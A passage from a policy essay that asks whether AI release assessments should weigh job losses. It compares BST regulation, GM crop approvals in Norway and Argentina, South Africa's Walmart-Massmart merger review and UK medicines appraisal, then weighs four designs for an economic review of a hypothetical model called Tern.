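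The ban may well have been right on animal welfare grounds, because the evidence about mastitis had strengthened. Dunlop also points to trade rules, under which the United States could demand scientific reasons for a ban. But the policy stayed the same for a decade while its justification changed, so an outsider can't tell whether the cows' health or the milk quotas mattered more. Economic concerns still affected the decision even though Europe had rejected an explicit economic test, and they made the scientific advice harder to trust.

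The United States kept the safety and economic questions further apart. The Food and Drug Administration approved BST in 1993 after a scientific review, and Congress separately paused sales for 90 days, until February 1994. Congress could delay sales for economic reasons without asking the scientists to change their findings.

The European case is a warning for people who want AI laws to cover only catastrophic risks. An official who wanted to block Tern to protect call-center jobs could not legally do so for that reason under such a law, and so would have a reason to exaggerate how useful Tern is to hackers. A separate process for raising concerns about jobs could relieve some of the resulting pressure on safety testers.

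### Genetically modified crops in Norway and Argentina

Norway and Argentina made economic or social criteria explicit. Under Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993, officials must give considerable weight to a genetically modified organism's benefit to society and contribution to sustainable development, as well as its risks. A group of scientists assesses health and environmental risks, while an advisory board considers ethics, social benefit and sustainability. The government then decides.

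Norway's scientific review therefore stays visible even when the government refuses a crop on other grounds, so a seed company can see whether its crop failed on safety or on social benefit. But "benefit to society" is vague enough to justify almost any refusal, and Norway hasn't approved any genetically modified crop for farming. The social criteria may not explain this, since Norway's small market and short growing season have given seed companies little reason to press for approval.

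Argentina's economic review is narrower. Regulators assess a crop's environmental and food safety, and a separate review considers whether growing it would harm exports. In 2015 the government approved a drought-tolerant soybean, but made its sale depend on approval by China, the main buyer of Argentine soybeans. China approved it in 2022. In 2020 Argentina approved a drought-tolerant wheat on the condition that Brazil would accept it. Brazil approved flour made from the wheat in November 2021, and Argentine farmers got full permission to grow the wheat in May 2022.

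Argentina's technical findings didn't have to change while it waited, and anyone could check whether Brazil had approved the flour, as the economic condition required. But the condition protected established grain exporters at the expense of farmers in dry regions and the company that developed the seeds, and it effectively gave foreign governments a veto. A jobs test for AI could protect incumbents in the same way, and its result would be less clear, because no government decision could settle whether Tern will displace fewer than 100,000 people.

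### Jobs in South African merger review

South Africa's Competition Act is a closer parallel to an employment test for AI. Officials reviewing a merger must consider its effect on jobs as well as competition, and they can block the merger or attach conditions. In a later Constitutional Court case about limits on layoffs, Judge Dodson linked this rule to the country's unemployment rate, which is among the highest in the world.

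In September 2010 the American retailer Walmart announced that it would buy 51% of Massmart, a South African retail group. The two companies did not compete in South Africa, and the Competition Tribunal found no threat to competition. The whole dispute was therefore about the public interest (Davis and Zondi, 2012, *Minister of Economic Development and Others v Competition Tribunal and Others*). Three government ministers, several unions and a small-business group took part.

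Their forecasts differed widely. Massmart's chief executive expected the number of store employees to grow by about 20% in three years, a forecast the unions called speculation. The ministers argued that if the merged company shifted 10% of its purchases to imports, South Africa could lose up to 40,000 manufacturing jobs, according to a South African Government statement. The Tribunal thought the retail workforce would probably stay the same size or grow. It also gave weight to lower prices, which would mainly help poor customers.

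The Tribunal approved the merger in May 2011 with conditions that had begun as offers from the companies:

- Massmart could not lay anyone off because of the merger for two years.
- It had to give preference in hiring to 503 workers it had dismissed in June 2010.
- It had to honor its existing union agreements and leave the main union's position unchallenged for at least three years.
- It had to spend 100 million rand on helping local suppliers.

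The unions wanted more, including company-wide bargaining and a closed shop, which would have required workers to belong to the union. The Tribunal refused both because Massmart had resisted them before Walmart arrived. The unions also wanted the company to keep buying a set share of its goods locally. The Tribunal thought this requirement would be hard to measure, break trade agreements and bind Massmart while its rivals could import freely. The main retail union said it would not have taken the same attitude to a different foreign buyer, so Walmart's reputation was part of the dispute.

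The ministers then challenged the hearing as unfair, partly because they thought the Tribunal had allowed too little time. The hearing ran from 9 to 16 May (Competition Tribunal of South Africa, *Walmart Stores Inc and Massmart Holdings Limited*, 2011). The competition authority replied that if the ministers won, tribunals would find it harder to decide mergers quickly.

In March 2012 the appeal court upheld Wal-Mart's acquisition of Massmart, finding that it would do more good than harm. The Tribunal had found no evidence that the merger caused Massmart to lay off 503 workers. PYMNTS's *Competition Appeal Court approves Massmart acquisition by Wal-Mart* reports that the appeal court concluded the two were connected and ordered Massmart to take the workers back. If two courts can disagree about why one company dismissed 503 identifiable people, assessors will often disagree about whether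 an AI model caused a layoff.

The court also ordered an expert study of the merger's effects on small suppliers. According to Mondaq, the companies chose one economist, while the government and the union chose Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate, and James Hodge. In October 2012, two years after the merger was announced, the court raised the supplier fund to as much as 200 million rand, on top of about 40 million rand of earlier spending, according to the South African Government's *Competition Appeal Court orders Wal-Mart to set up a multimillion rand supplier*.

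The 200 million rand does not match either side's forecast. If the ministers were right that 40,000 jobs would be lost, it came to only 5,000 rand per job. If Massmart was right, local workers needed no compensation. The figure looks like a compromise, and a regulator with power over AI releases would probably make similar ones.

Still, the case doesn't show that economic criteria make fair review impossible. The courts heard evidence in public, gave reasons and rejected demands unrelated to the merger. Nobody changed the competition finding to get a better deal for workers. The Tribunal considered competition first and the public interest afterward, which made it easier to see which issue led to each condition.

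A merger is also much easier to assess than a general AI model. The Tribunal knew both companies, how many people they employed and which union represented the workers. Massmart could promise not to dismiss its own staff, but an AI developer can't promise that thousands of customers won't dismiss theirs.

### How medicines keep the two judgments apart

Britain assigns the safety and economic assessments of medicines to different bodies. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency decides whether a drug is safe, effective and well made. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether the National Health Service in England should pay for it. If NICE rejects an approved drug as too expensive, patients can still legally buy it privately.

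NICE compares a drug's extra cost with the health it adds. For example, a drug that costs £16,000 and gives a patient the equivalent of half a year in full health costs £32,000 per year gained. For a long time NICE usually accepted drugs that cost up to £20,000 to £30,000 per year gained. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise that range to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a trade deal with the United States. The increase brings the £32,000 drug within the range, though the evidence about the drug hasn't changed.

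Separating the economic review from the safety review therefore did not keep politics out of the economic decision. The government had also intervened in 2011, when it set up a fund to pay for cancer drugs that NICE had turned down. But the pressure fell on NICE, which judges value for money, and neither the trade deal nor the cancer fund required the safety regulator to call a dangerous drug safe.

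NICE can influence the use of medicines without banning any, partly because the National Health Service buys most of the country's medicines. No single customer buys most AI. A public body that assessed AI's effects on jobs could advise government departments on their own purchases, such as software for a tax office's phone lines, but private call centers could ignore its advice.

### The risk of staying silent about jobs

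Limiting a pre-release assessment to technical questions can be a sensible division of labor, but it is still a political choice about which harms count. If testers look for cyberattacks and not for unemployment, a model that passes can go on sale however many workers it displaces, and those workers bear the loss. Kinchy, Kleinman and Autry make a similar point about genetically modified crops in *Against Free Markets, Against Science?*, arguing that advocates of biotechnology combined free-market arguments with appeals to science to move decisions further from politics.

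A safety process that ignores the harm people fear most may also lose their support. The debate over BST, a hormone given to dairy cows, suggests that scientific approval isn't always enough to keep that support. Tesco, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op said they would not stock milk from treated cows, and members of both main British parties signed motions against the hormone, although the government insisted that science should decide. But shoppers were probably more worried about their milk than about small farms, so this is only weak evidence that fear of job losses would have the same effect.

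There is also some evidence against this worry. Economic Security Project Action, a guaranteed-income group, signed the September letter to the Senate even though the letter left out jobs. Groups concerned about workers may therefore support safety rules that leave jobs to other laws. They could withdraw that support if unemployment rose quickly and the other laws never passed.

In 1989, Curry answered that farm policy should deal with the effects on farmers. That was reasonable as long as farm policy did so. Likewise, telling a worker displaced by AI that jobs are a matter for labor policy is more convincing when the government has wage insurance and retraining ready.

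### Four designs

The risks to safety evaluation depend on whether an economic assessment is a chapter in the system card, a separate published report, the work of a separate public body or a condition for release.

| Design | Risk of crowding out | Risk of politicization | Other main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter in the system card | High if safety testers write it, because it is due on release day | Low | The developer can choose flattering results |
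| Separate published report | Low if other staff write it and it can come out later | Low | The developer still controls the data |
| Separate public body | Low with its own budget, high if it shares the safety center's | Moderate | It needs money and data from others |
| Release gate | High, because the forecast must be ready before release | High | It requires more accuracy than forecasters can offer |

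A chapter on economic effects in the system card is the easiest form of economic review to introduce. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card had one, and it made no contentious forecasts. The risk is that a company assigns the chapter to its safety team in the last week before release. The company could reduce that risk by having other staff write the chapter and limiting it to facts they already have, such as prices, test results and the kinds of work customers do with earlier models.

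A separate report gives economists more time and lets them include early data on how customers use the new model. It also leaves the system card to the safety team. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's figures unless someone checked them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California's frontier AI law takes this approach to safety. Companies choose their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify their claims. An auditor could similarly check whether a developer had accurately reported how customers used its model, without having to decide whether the resulting jobs forecast was right.

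A separate public body could combine data from several developers and would not profit from a release, but it would still depend on politicians. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report and accused her, without evidence, of rigging the figures. That year the Environmental Protection Agency replaced its independent research office with a unit inside its Administrator's office (Graham, 2026, *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*). The AI testing center has stopped publishing its safety reports, and ABC News reported concerns that the White House could alter or mute its findings. Supporters of closer ties to the White House reply that such ties could bring the center more prominence and money.

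Safety evaluation already lacks independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by evaluators they select, and calls for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Asking the existing center to also assess effects on jobs would give politicians another reason to interfere with an already weak institution.

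An economic body would be safer from political interference in a separate agency with a budget fixed for several years. It should announce publication dates in advance, so that a missing report would be obvious, and publish its data and assumptions, so that outside economists could repeat the calculation if someone changed the result. None of this would stop a determined president, but interference would be easier to see and less likely to reach the safety testers, who would work in a different agency.

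A release gate has the highest risk of both crowding out and politicizing safety evaluation. If one office controlled the gate and judged both safety and jobs, it could trade one against the other. A developer with a worrying result in a cyber test might offer to open a large office in a senator's state or postpone sales to call centers. Officials who would never take money to overlook a security flaw might overlook it in exchange for 5,000 jobs and describe the decision as weighing the public interest. The South African approach of judging the technical question first would help, provided no economic promise could overturn a failed safety assessment.

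A gate is especially easy to manipulate because job forecasts are uncertain. The earlier forecast that Tern would reduce call-center employment by about 6% assumed that half of all call centers would adopt it within a year. If an official assumed 40% adoption instead, the forecast would fall to about 4.9%, just below the 5% limit, and Tern could go on sale. Both assumptions are plausible, so nobody could show that the official had chosen the lower one for political reasons.
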